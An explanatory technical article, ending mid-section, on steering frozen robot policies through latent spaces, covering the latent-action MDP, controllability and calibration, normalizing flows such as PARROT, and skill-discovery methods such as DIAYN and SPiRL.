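# Steering Learned Policies Through a Latent Space, and the Controllability of Hierarchical Agents

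## What does it mean for one policy to steer another through a latent space?

Steering a policy through a latent space means changing what a trained policy does by choosing some of its inputs, while its weights stay fixed. This requires two layers. The lower layer is the trained policy, which maps the current situation and a few extra numbers to actions. The upper layer is a controller that chooses those numbers. The numbers are called latent variables, and the set of values they can take is the latent space. They have no fixed meaning outside the policy, since the effect of a value such as 1.25 depends on how the lower layer was trained.

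Most current examples come from robotics. A laboratory may have a large policy, trained on thousands of human demonstrations, that handles many tasks but does badly on a new one. Retraining it is slow and expensive. Instead, the laboratory can freeze the large policy's weights and train a much smaller upper layer to find the inputs that make it do the new task. The idea is older than current robot policies. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2018) already used the word "steer" in this sense, for stacks of policies that moved simulated bodies.

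### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent is in a state, s, and takes an action, a. The environment returns a reward, a single number, and a new state, s'. For a robot arm, the state might hold the joint angles and a camera image, the action might be the motor commands for the next fraction of a second, and the reward might be 1 when the cube lands in the bowl and 0 otherwise. Because wheels slip and objects roll, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so a transition rule, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each one.

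A policy is a rule for acting. For every state it gives either one action or a probability for each action. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The states, actions, rewards, transition rule and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, which *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes as the standard formalism in the field. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

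Broadly, learning algorithms either estimate the return from each action in each state and favour the best action, or adjust the policy directly to increase the return. Steering through a latent space depends on the fact that many algorithms of both kinds need only a set of actions to choose from and a record of the states and rewards that followed, not a model of how the environment works.

### The latent-action problem

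The lower layer can be written as a function, a = f(s, z), that maps a state s and a latent variable z to an action a. While the lower layer is being trained, many of these systems draw z at random from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Once the lower layer is trained, the upper layer chooses z instead.

A cart on a straight rail gives a simple example. Its state s is its position in centimetres and its action a is the distance it moves next, so its next position is s' = s + a. If the lower layer sets a = f(s, z) = 0.5 + 2z, then s' = s + 0.5 + 2z. The action a no longer appears in the equation, and the cart now takes z as its command.

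The general derivation makes the same substitution. In the original problem the agent picks a, the next state follows P(s' | s, a), and the reward is r(s, a). Put f(s, z) in place of a, and the next state follows P(s' | s, f(s, z)), while the reward becomes r(s, f(s, z)). The lower layer is frozen, so neither expression changes while the upper layer learns. Each depends only on s and z. They therefore qualify as a transition rule and a reward function in their own right:

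P_Z(s' | s, z) = P(s' | s, f(s, z))

r_Z(s, z) = r(s, f(s, z))

The latent-action problem is a new Markov decision process with the same states, starting conditions and discount factor as the original, but its actions are the latent values z. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation and treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so virtually any reinforcement learning algorithm can choose z.

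Haarnoja and colleagues had allowed for a lower layer that acts partly at random even after z is fixed. If π(a | s, z) is the probability of action a given the state and the latent, the new transition rule is an average over the actions that might come out:

P_Z(s' | s, z) = ∫ P(s' | s, a) π(a | s, z) da

They also pointed out that the process can continue beyond two layers. The upper layer can have its own latent input, and a third policy can then treat the two layers below it as the environment.

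The upper layer only needs to be able to submit a state and a latent value to the lower layer and get an action back. Wagenmaker and colleagues observe that this would permit steering a proprietary policy over an online interface, without access to its weights. Freezing the lower layer matters because retraining it halfway through changes P_Z, and what the upper layer has learned about z = 1.25 may no longer hold. The substitution is exact only when f depends on nothing but s and z, so if the lower layer carries over information from earlier steps, the designer must count that information as part of the state.

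Most importantly, the best return in the latent-action problem can never exceed the best return in the original problem, because every upper layer combined with f is an ordinary policy in the original problem. It will be lower if f cannot produce the actions that the best policy takes. Klissarov and colleagues make the same point about agents restricted to a fixed repertoire of skills. A ready-made door-opening skill saves the agent from learning the motor control, but it fails on a sticking door that needs a push and a jiggle the skill does not include. Restricting the agent this way does make its search smaller. Haarnoja and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of return by using invertible lower layers, in which every action corresponds to exactly one latent value at each state.

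### Where the latent input enters

The function f(s, z) covers several different designs. In the policies of Haarnoja and colleagues, z is a new set of numbers at every time step, as in the cart example. In other designs, z is a skill code that selects a behaviour lasting many steps, such as walking to the left, so the upper layer decides less often. A diffusion or flow policy starts from random noise and turns it step by step into an action chunk (a short sequence of robot commands), and Wagenmaker and colleagues let the upper layer choose the starting noise. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) act on a sequence model's internal activations by changing the residual stream, the running vector that each block of the model reads and adds to. In *Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker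 Figure, a slow model interprets images and language 7 to 9 times a second and passes a single latent vector to a fast policy that issues commands 200 times a second.

One agent can use more than one of these entry points. The upper layer in *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) sets both the starting noise of a frozen policy and a second latent that adjusts the policy's intermediate representations. According to the paper, the noise mainly determines the overall kind of behaviour, while the second latent gives more direct control as the policy generates the action chunk.

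The derivation fits some of these cases better than others. When a skill code runs for a variable number of steps, one upper-layer decision spans many time steps, and its reward is the discounted sum of the rewards earned during them. Klissarov and colleagues treat this case as a semi-Markov decision process, which keeps the logic of the derivation and lets the duration vary. Helix fits less well because Figure trained its slow and fast models together, with error signals passing back from the fast model through the latent vector into the slow one, so f was not frozen during training. Treating the lower layer as a fixed part of the environment therefore describes the finished robot but not its training. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that keeps the latent link between the two models and adds a third layer beneath them, which handles balance and contact at 1,000 steps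 a second.

### Commands in words

People more often direct robots with sentences. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text. Its inputs are a camera image and an instruction such as "open the fridge." In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) carried out the same derivation with the instruction in place of z. They froze the VLA, treated it as part of the environment, and trained an upper layer whose actions are sentences. Formally, their "semantic MDP" is the same construction as the latent-action problem.

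Unlike a latent vector, a sentence means something to people who have never seen the policy. A bystander can tell whether a robot has followed the instruction "open the fridge", but not whether it has followed z = 1.25, because the only thing to compare the result with is the lower layer's own behaviour. Shared meaning also shortens the search, because people can use common sense to list plausible instructions but not plausible latent vectors. Bhatia and colleagues have a separate vision-language model propose a small set of plausible instructions based on the scene, and the upper layer learns which of them work.

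But a sentence that makes sense to a person may not have the intended effect on the policy. In one example, the VLA fails at "put the hammer on the plate and pick up the mushroom", partly because it confuses the hammer with other objects. The robot acts correctly when told "move down and grasp", which does not mention the hammer. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) reports that the link from words to actions is often counter-intuitive, and that in some cases the words have no influence on the actions. The skill may also lie outside the policy's support, the set of actions to which it gives non-negligible probability, as when someone asks a pick-and-place robot to pour from a cup. Sentences can also be too coarse. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) put a latent code between a language model and a robot policy on the grounds that some tasks do not break down into simple instructions and some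 details are hard to put into words. So an upper layer has to learn from experience what its commands do, whether it issues sentences or numbers, though sentences have the advantage that people can read them.

### Reachability, controllability and calibration

The latent-action problem is well defined for any lower layer, even one in which z has no effect. Whether the upper layer can do anything useful is a separate question, which control theory has the vocabulary to describe. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) adapts that vocabulary to generative models. Its definitions apply to layered agents with little change because they allow the control input to be anything from a prompt to an intervention on activations.

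For a starting state x₀, a set U of allowed inputs and a number of steps t, the reachable set contains every outcome y that some sequence of inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U produces at step t. An outcome can be in this set even if no one knows how to find a sequence that produces it.

A system is controllable on a set of outcomes if it can reach every outcome in the set from every starting state. For example, if a robot can put a cup on the shelf when it starts facing the shelf but not when it starts facing away, that outcome is in the reachable set of the first starting state but not the second. The robot is therefore not controllable on any set of outcomes that includes the cup being on the shelf.

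Calibration means that the outcome depends predictably on the input. Cheng and colleagues measure it with a rank correlation (whether more input always gives more output), a linear correlation (whether the output follows a straight line) and the average gap between the requested and produced values. The gap is meaningful only if the input is a request in the same units as the outcome. A latent variable has no units, so the correlations are more natural measures for latent steering.

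A controller needs all three properties because lacking any one causes a different problem. If the outcome is unreachable, even the best upper layer fails. If the outcome is reachable only from some states, the controller may pass every laboratory test and then get stuck elsewhere. If the system is controllable but badly calibrated, the right input exists but is hard to find, because the controller can't predict the effect of z = 1.5 from the effects of z = 1 and z = 2, and a small error in z can produce a large error in the outcome.

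Experiments with small language models show that a model can be controllable without being well calibrated. Cheng and colleagues asked the models for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after every attempt told each model how far off it was, giving both the requested and the achieved value. With five worked examples in the prompt, both Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce the full range of formality within five turns from an estimated 90% or more of the starting conversations. By that measure they were equally controllable, but Qwen3-4B followed the requests more faithfully, with a median error of 0.09, and both tended to overshoot the target despite the feedback. A third model, SmolLM3-3B, was not controllable on the task at all. The inputs were prompts, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, starting states and measure.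 The experiments don't estimate how often controllability and calibration differ in robots.

### Three lower layers and one target

Suppose the cart sits at a fixed position, the task requires the action a = 3, and the engineers trained the lower layer with z drawn from a standard Gaussian. Whether the upper layer succeeds then depends entirely on f.

Let the lower layer be a = 0.5 + 2z, and let the target action be 3. The upper layer must then choose z = (3 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. About one draw in five from a standard Gaussian falls further from zero than that, so the lower layer received such values throughout its training. The response is also regular, since raising z by 0.1 always raises a by 0.2. The upper layer can therefore steer the lower one at this state. Controllability is still an open question, because it concerns every state, and the formula may be different two centimetres along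 the rail. The example also shows why the upper layer must learn its choice, since the most typical latent, z = 0, gives a = 0.5, which is far from the target. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real policies. Zero is the centre of the prior, but nothing in training made it the input with the highest reward.

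Now let a = sign(z), which is 1 for every positive z and −1 for every negative z. The reachable set is {−1, 1}, plus 0 if z is exactly 0, so it does not contain the target. This lower layer therefore lacks reachability, and with it controllability on any set of actions that includes 3. The upper layer can do no better than a = 1, however long it trains, because f limits which actions it can reach. Infinitely many latents also produce the same action. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect a milder form of this in diffusion policies wherever the human demonstrators all acted similarly.

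In the last case, a = 1 + 0.001z, whether the target a = 3 is reachable depends on which inputs U allows. The policy is invertible and its response is linear, so if U contains every real number, z = 2000 reaches the target. But a standard Gaussian yields a value beyond ±5 less than once in a million draws. Nearly all the lower layer's actions in training therefore lay between 0.995 and 1.005, and no practical training run would have drawn 2000. If U contains only values that the prior plausibly produces, the policy cannot reach a = 3. It lacks reachability within the range of its training. With a real lower layer, calibration is doubtful too, because a neural network's behaving like 1 + 0.001z for small z is no evidence about its output at 2000.

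Wang and colleagues guard against such inputs by subtracting a penalty, λ‖z‖², from the reward, where ‖z‖ is the size of the latent and λ sets the penalty's strength. For illustration, suppose λ = 0.01 and the task reward is −(a − 3)². For a = 0.5 + 2z, the best latent moves only from 1.25 to about 1.247, so the action is 2.99, close to the target of 3. For a = 1 + 0.001z, reaching the target would require a latent of 2000, which incurs a penalty of 40,000. The best latent is now about 0.2, and the cart moves 1.0002 centimetres instead of 3. The penalty keeps the upper layer's choices close to inputs that the lower layer received in training, but in this second case it also stops the cart from reaching its target.

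## Can the upper layer always undo what the lower layer does?

An upper layer can in principle undo what the lower layer does if the lower layer is invertible, but in practice it often fails to. Haarnoja and colleagues argued in 2018 that the upper layer "can always undo any behavior in the lower layer" that harms the task, because every action has a latent value that produces it.

Haarnoja and colleagues were reacting against earlier hierarchies, whose designers limited the layers to make them depend on each other. Some designers hid part of the observation from the lower layer so that it could not solve the task alone. Others let the upper layer choose only from a short list of skills. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted every layer to see the full state and attempt the whole task, leaving an easier problem for the layer above. For this they needed a lower layer that responds to its latent variables,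 and a map from latents to actions that can produce every action.

### Why the lower layer uses its latent

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a policy no reason to use a latent variable. If one action is best, the policy can produce it whatever the latent value, and then the upper layer has nothing to steer. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

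J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its actions in a given state. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. As α approaches 0, the objective approaches the ordinary one.

In this design, the state and the latent together determine the lower layer's action, so the layer can increase its entropy bonus only by mapping different latent values to different actions. Suppose the cart from the previous section makes a single move with reward −(a − 3)², and its lower layer has the form a = m + wh, where h is a standard Gaussian latent. The expected reward is −(m − 3)² − w², and the entropy is ln w plus a constant. If the entropy bonus has weight α, the best centre is m = 3 and the best width is w = √(α/2). With α = 2 the width is 1, so changing h moves the cart noticeably. With α = 0.02 the width is 0.1. Without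 the bonus, the width shrinks to zero and the latent has no effect.

When many actions earn about the same reward, a policy can spread its choices among them and lose almost no reward. A simulated robot rewarded for speed in any direction therefore learns to run in many directions, and the latent determines which one.

### One coupling layer, forwards and backwards

To make the map invertible, Haarnoja and colleagues used a normalizing flow. This is a neural network that turns a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a complicated one through steps that a computer can reverse exactly. Theirs consisted of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the latent into two parts, copies one part unchanged, and uses that part to decide how to scale and shift the other:

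a₁ = h₁

a₂ = h₂ · exp(σ) + μ

A small neural network computes σ and μ from h₁ and the current state. Let h = (0.5, 1), and suppose the network returns σ = ln 2 and μ = 1. Then a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1 · 2 + 1 = 3, so the action is (0.5, 3).

To recover the latent from the action, we start with the part that the layer copied, h₁ = a₁ = 0.5. Putting 0.5 and the same state into the same network gives σ = ln 2 and μ = 1 again, so h₂ = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. This never requires inverting the network that computes σ and μ, so that network can be as complicated as the designer likes. A single coupling layer always leaves a₁ equal to h₁, so designers stack several and alternate the part they copy. Haarnoja and colleagues used two layers per policy.

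The change-of-variables formula gives the probability density of the resulting action:

π(a | s) = p(h) · |det(∂f/∂h)|⁻¹

Here p(h) is the density of the prior at the latent, and the determinant measures how much the map f stretches the space around it. In the example, the layer copies h₁ and doubles h₂, so the determinant is exp(σ) = 2. (Changing h₁ also changes σ and μ, but this slants the stretched region without changing its area.) The prior's density at (0.5, 1) is about 0.085, and the policy's density at (0.5, 3) is half that, about 0.043, because the same probability covers twice the area.

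Exact densities make the entropy bonus easy to compute. For this layer, the action entropy equals the prior's entropy plus the average of σ, so the bonus directly rewards the network for stretching the latent space over more actions.

### Training one layer at a time

Haarnoja and colleagues trained their hierarchies from the bottom up, freezing the lowest layer before training a second policy on the resulting latent-action problem. Every layer used soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. The layers could all share one reward, or the lower layers could learn from a rough substitute for the real task's reward while the top layer learned the task itself.

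The first experiments trained a single layer on standard simulated bodies, from a two-joint swimmer to a humanoid with 21 actuators. Across five random seeds, this single-layer method generally matched or beat four other reinforcement learning algorithms, most clearly on the harder bodies. Because there was no upper layer, these experiments tested the policy's design rather than steering.

The next experiment added a second layer on the two hardest benchmarks, a four-legged robot called Ant and the Humanoid. Both layers had the same reward. The two-layer policy beat the single layer by a large margin, and the gain was larger when the lower layer had trained longer before it was frozen. To check whether the gain came from the extra parameters, Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a single policy with four coupling layers, about the size of the two-layer stack, all at once. It did about as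 well as the ordinary single layer on Ant and worse on Humanoid, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement apparently comes from training in stages.

The last experiment put Ant in a simple maze with three possible goals. The robot received 1,000 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so a robot moving at random would almost never learn anything. Haarnoja and colleagues first trained the lower layer for 4 million steps in an open space, with a reward for speed in any direction. They then froze it and trained an upper layer on the maze reward alone. They compared this with four ways of training a single layer:

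| Starting point | Reward in the maze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Goal only | Failed |
| Already able to run | Goal only | Learned slowly |
| Untrained | Goal plus speed | Learned slowly, stopped short of the best solution |
| Already able to run | Goal plus speed | Learned much faster, stopped short of the best solution |

The two-layer agent learned faster, and its final distance from the goal was less than a quarter of that of the next best method, the pretrained policy with the combined reward. The speed bonus distorted the task for the single-layer policies, but the two-layer agent received it only during pretraining. The learning curves leave out the 4 million pretraining steps. Haarnoja and colleagues justify this by pointing out that they reused the same lower layer for all three goals.

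These are good results for layered training, but none of the experiments required the upper layer to undo what the lower layer did. On the benchmarks, both layers pursued the same reward. In the maze, the robot needed to run, and the episode ended when it reached the goal, so the upper layer never had to make it stop.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Invertibility guarantees that a suitable latent exists, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find it. The change-of-variables formula shows why an unusual action can be hard to find. When the policy gives an action very low density, either p(h) is very small or the determinant is very large. A small p(h) puts the latent far outside the range the prior normally produces, like the value of 2000 the cart needed in the previous section. A large determinant means that a tiny region of latent space covers a wide range of actions, so the upper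 layer has to be very precise. If exp(σ) were 1,000, an error of 0.01 in h₂ would move a₂ by 10.

*FlowPG* (2024) provides some direct evidence about where the usual actions end up in the latent space. It trains flows to produce only valid actions, and reports that with a Gaussian prior the valid region tends to lie close to zero. An upper layer starts its search at the centre, so it is likely to try actions outside that region last.

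The training objective of Haarnoja and colleagues also discourages large latents. Their upper layers have a Gaussian action prior, which replaces the plain entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian. For a fixed spread, the penalty grows with half the squared distance of the average latent from zero. An upper layer that had to hold one latent coordinate at 10 would lose about 50 units of scaled reward at every step. It would undo the lower layer only if it gained more than that from the task by doing so.

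Another limit is that an invertible map doesn't reduce the number of decisions the upper layer makes. The latent must have as many dimensions as the action, so the Humanoid's upper layer chooses 21 numbers at every step, just as it would without a lower layer. The benefit is that most of its choices now lead to sensible movement.

The maze experiment was a partial exception because the upper layer held each latent for three steps. This cut the number of decisions to a third, but the upper layer could freely choose only the first of the three actions. The next two depended on how the lower layer responded to the same latent in new states, so the upper layer could not produce most sequences of three actions.

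Finally, the guarantee means that an upper layer can undo an invertible lower layer's good habits as well as its bad ones. Suppose engineers train such a lower layer to move slowly near people. The training only makes fast movements less likely. Each of them still has a latent, which an upper layer rewarded for speed could learn to use. The flow in *FlowPG* differs because it is designed to map the latent space onto valid actions alone, which limits the actions it can produce, not just the ones it usually produces. A later section discusses whether such limits keep an agent safe.

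### PARROT and the test of mismatched training

Two years later, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to robot arms in *Parrot*, learning the lower layer from recorded behaviour instead of rewards. This layer was a normalizing flow with four coupling layers. They trained it to give high probability to the actions in 50,000 successful simulated trajectories, in which scripted controllers grasped and moved more than 50 everyday objects. Each trajectory had 25 steps, and the flow's only observation was a small camera image. They call the trained flow a "behavioral prior", which is distinct from the Gaussian prior on its latent.

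Singh and colleagues then froze the flow and trained an upper layer on new tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as putting a vase in a basket. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. At the start, the upper layer drew latents from the Gaussian, which already made the arm reach for objects instead of moving aimlessly. Across three random seeds, PARROT solved all the tasks and was much faster than the alternatives. Soft actor-critic without the flow made no progress on any task, and a policy that first imitated the data and then continued with reinforcement learning made progress on two.

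Two other methods gave the upper layer a latent space built with a variational autoencoder, a generative model whose map need not be invertible. They started about as well as PARROT but levelled off much earlier. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to invertibility, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because a variational autoencoder also differs from a flow in how it learns and how closely it fits the data.

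Like Haarnoja and colleagues, they wrote that the agent keeps "full control", since every action corresponds to some point that the Gaussian could produce. That is true, but a Gaussian gives some density to every real number, even 2000, so the point for a given action may be extremely improbable. In one of their own experiments, this control was of little use. They trained a flow only on grasping and asked the upper layer to learn pick-and-place tasks, in which the robot must also let go. Success stayed close to zero. The gripper never opened in the training data, and the upper layer did not learn to use the latent that would open it. A flow trained on pick-and-place, however, worked well for grasping. They acknowledge in their conclusion that an action missing from the training data can become very improbable.

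Other researchers found the same limit. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (2021) compared PARROT with a library of hand-written movements in a simulated kitchen. PARROT was competitive on easier tasks such as opening the microwave, but could not solve the hardest ones and struggled with subtasks absent from its demonstrations.

Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026) test this most directly in *APC-RL*. They placed a point in the centre of a simple maze with four possible goals and controlled it with two numbers, its acceleration in each direction. They trained a flow on expert demonstrations for one goal, froze it, and had PARROT's upper layer learn to reach the other three. After 1.5 million steps, its success rate was 0%. Soft actor-critic learned the same tasks without a flow, so PARROT failed because of the frozen lower layer. When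 the demonstrations matched the goal, PARROT was the fastest method compared.

A lower layer that was only mediocre also limited what the upper layer achieved. Rietz and colleagues trained a flow on about 30,000 steps of a person playing a car-racing game. Soft actor-critic trained from scratch reached a near-optimal score of about 900 after 250,000 steps, whereas PARROT, using this flow, barely improved on the person's average. In a simulated kitchen, they also found that they could not use the apparent similarity of tasks or movements to predict which demonstrations would transfer to a new task.

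All these experiments used three random seeds, and they show only that one family of learning algorithms failed within a fixed budget. A better way of exploring the latent space might get better results. Still, the maze had only two action dimensions and a flow that was invertible by construction, which are close to the best conditions for the upper layer to undo what the lower layer does.

Rietz and colleagues responded by letting the agent bypass the flow. Their agent has several lower layers, one of which passes its input through unchanged as the action, and at each step a selector favours the layer with the highest estimated return. The agent solved the mismatched maze tasks in roughly 500,000 steps and reached the best racing scores in about 30,000. Invertibility also lets all the upper-layer policies learn from every step, because whichever lower layer acts, the agent can invert every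 other flow to find the latent that would have produced the same action. Without this sharing, or with a learned selector in place of the simple rule, the agent no longer reached the best racing scores consistently.

### Why robotics moved to other policies

Despite PARROT's results, robotics researchers largely stopped using normalizing flows for a few years, mainly because flows seemed to imitate people badly. PARROT had used scripted data, which is less varied than demonstrations from people. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) tested a flow modelled on PARROT's lower layer, with no upper layer to correct it. The flow drove a simulated car to its destination in 3% of attempts and completed at least one kitchen task in 4%. The paper's own method, which picks a rough action from a set of clusters and then refines it, scored 98% and 99%.

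Diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*, then offered a more successful alternative. The network that removes the noise doesn't have to be invertible, so its designers can choose almost any architecture. Chi and colleagues argued that a diffusion policy copes well with demonstrations that disagree. If some people push a block from the left and others from the right, the policy learns both and commits to one, whereas a cruder model might average the two into a useless action. It also trains stably and can produce a long sequence of actions at once. On 15 tasks, it improved on the previous best methods by an average of 46.9%.

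To gain speed, the generalist robot policy π0 then replaced diffusion with flow matching, which learns a more direct path from noise to action and so needs fewer steps (*Flowing With Purpose*, 2026). Unlike a normalizing flow built from coupling layers, a flow-matching policy is not guaranteed to be invertible when it takes only a few coarse steps, though it normally would be with infinitely fine ones. Wagenmaker and colleagues accepted the loss of guaranteed invertibility when they moved PARROT's approach to diffusion policies, on the grounds that normalizing flows had performed poorly in robotics.

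That poor record may have reflected the older designs more than invertibility itself. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025) built a simple flow from coupling layers and invertible linear maps. It ranked first on two of four imitation tasks and in the top two on the others, with about a tenth of a diffusion policy's computing time per action and a sixth of its parameters. In *NinA*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) replaced the diffusion part of a vision-language-action model with a flow, which matched its performance and ran faster. The flow policy in *NF-VLA* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 98.35% of 2,000 episodes on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with a reported 96.85% for π0.5, a successor to π0.

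Flows have returned mostly because they give exact probabilities, not because an upper layer can undo them, and their designers now add parts that weaken the guarantee that it can. Deng and colleagues finish each action with a correction that shifts it towards actions to which the policy assigns higher probability. This raises success by 1.9 percentage points, but nothing ensures that the correction is invertible. In *RoMAN-Flow*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a more expressive flow, which is slow because it must compute the actions in a sequence one after another. They therefore train an ordinary network to imitate the flow in a single pass, cutting the delay by nearly a factor of ten. The robot runs this copy, which may have no latent for some actions that the original flow could produce.

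## What makes a lower layer respond to a skill code?

A lower layer responds to a skill code only if its training pushes it to behave differently under different codes. The upper layer holds each code for perhaps ten or a hundred steps, and the lower layer must choose a suitable action in every state along the way.

Suppose the cart from the earlier sections reaches a fork in its rail, where half the recorded drivers went left and half went right. A policy can imitate these recordings perfectly without using a code, by turning left or right at random and then letting its position determine where it goes next. An upper layer then has no way to select the left branch. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the code recoverable from the states the agent visits, by compressing demonstrations into codes, and by using goals as codes.

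### Codes that the agent's states reveal

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained skills without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN, draws a code z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each state which code is in use. The lower layer earns a reward for visiting states that make this easy:

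r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With four equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.25. If the lower layer ignores the code, the discriminator can do no better than 0.25, and the reward is zero. If each code takes the agent to a different corner of the room, q(z | s) rises to 1 and the reward rises to ln 4, about 1.39. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) points out that the average reward therefore estimates the logarithm of the effective number of skills. An average of 0.69 would mean the four codes produce only about two distinct behaviours.

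The reward comes from a longer objective:

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H is entropy. The first term, I(S; Z), ties the code to the states. The last term on the left discourages skills that differ only in actions with no visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it. The form on the right is easier to optimise and favours an even spread of codes, states that reveal the code, and skills that act as randomly as possible. The randomness pushes skills apart, because two random skills that stay close together will enter each other's states, which makes them harder for the discriminator to tell apart.

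Eysenbach and colleagues kept p(z) uniform throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned p(z) and soon sampled only a handful of skills. It sampled skills that were already distinct more often, so they received more training and the others never caught up.

With DIAYN, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. The researchers then trained an upper layer that chose a skill every 10 steps for the cheetah and every 100 steps for the ant. It learned to make the cheetah jump hurdles and the ant visit five waypoints in order, and it outperformed three non-hierarchical algorithms. The upper layer cannot choose an unfamiliar code, because it picks from the same finite list used to train the lower layer. However, it can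 switch to a skill in a state where the lower layer has had little practice with that skill.

The bigger weakness is that a small difference between states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, even if neither is useful. The ant did better at the waypoint task when the discriminator received only the position of the ant's centre of mass. The skills then had to differ in where the ant went rather than, say, how it held its legs. Restricting the input this way worked because the researchers already knew what the task would need.

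### The policies that distinguishable skills miss

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that even a large set of such skills does not, in general, include the best policy for every task.

We can describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, one policy might be the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). All the achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the reward depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner of this shape, and every corner is best for some reward. A set of skills that includes a best policy for every such reward would therefore need a policy at every corner.

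Maximising mutual information places every skill at a corner of the polytope, so each skill is the best policy for some reward. But it uses only the corners farthest from the average of the skills, and at the optimum these are all equally far from it. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, and the shared distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation that these |S| unknowns must satisfy, so unless the corners line up in a special way, there can be at most |S| distinct skills. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more codes, or making the code continuous, only duplicates existing skills.

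The theorem applies to an agent that picks one skill and keeps it. An upper layer that switches between skills can produce behaviour that no single skill produces, so the number of skills does not directly limit what a layered agent can do. But it limits the choices at each switch, and Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine warn that hierarchies built on such skills may be suboptimal. Their analysis also gives every skill its own parameters and ignores approximation errors, but in practice skills share one network.

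They proved a more favourable result about using the skills as a starting point. Suppose an adversary chooses the reward, and the agent is penalised both for falling short of the best policy and for moving away from its initial distribution over states. The best initial distribution is then the average of the skills' state distributions. However, the proof assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

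### Compressing demonstrations into codes

Where recordings of useful behaviour exist, a lower layer can learn its codes from them. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, did this with a variational autoencoder in a method called SPiRL. An encoder, q(z | a), turns a recorded sequence of actions a into a distribution over codes. A decoder, p(a | z), turns a code back into actions. Training maximises

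E_q[ log p(a | z) ] − β KL( q(z | a) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the information in the code, using the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output departs from the standard Gaussian prior p(z). Without this penalty, the encoder could place codes anywhere, and a latent drawn from the prior might decode into nonsense. If the penalty is too strong, the encoder may output the prior for every recording. This is posterior collapse, in which the code carries no information and the decoder learns to ignore it.

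In the example of the cart at the fork, β determines whether collapse is optimal. Suppose the decoder also receives the current state. Without a code, it gives the recorded turn a probability of 0.5, so the log-likelihood is −ln 2, or about −0.69. A code that identifies the turn raises the log-likelihood to 0, but it carries one bit of information, so its average KL term is at least 0.69 before weighting by β. With β = 1, the KL penalty is at least as large as the gain in log-likelihood, so ignoring the code is an optimal solution. With β = 0.1, the penalty can be as low as 0.07, so using the code can improve the objective.

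Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *OPAL*, identified this problem. They noted that when a single policy could have generated all the data, a standard variational autoencoder may reach its optimum with a decoder that ignores z. Their own decoder does receive the state, and they trained it with a constrained loss:

minimise E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) ] subject to E[ KL( q(z | τ) ‖ ρ(z | s₀) ) ] ≤ ε

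Here τ is a recorded stretch of states and actions, and ρ is a learned prior that predicts likely codes from the first state, s₀. In practice, a penalty of weight β replaces the constraint. A loose constraint, or a β below 1, encourages the encoder to give different stretches different codes.

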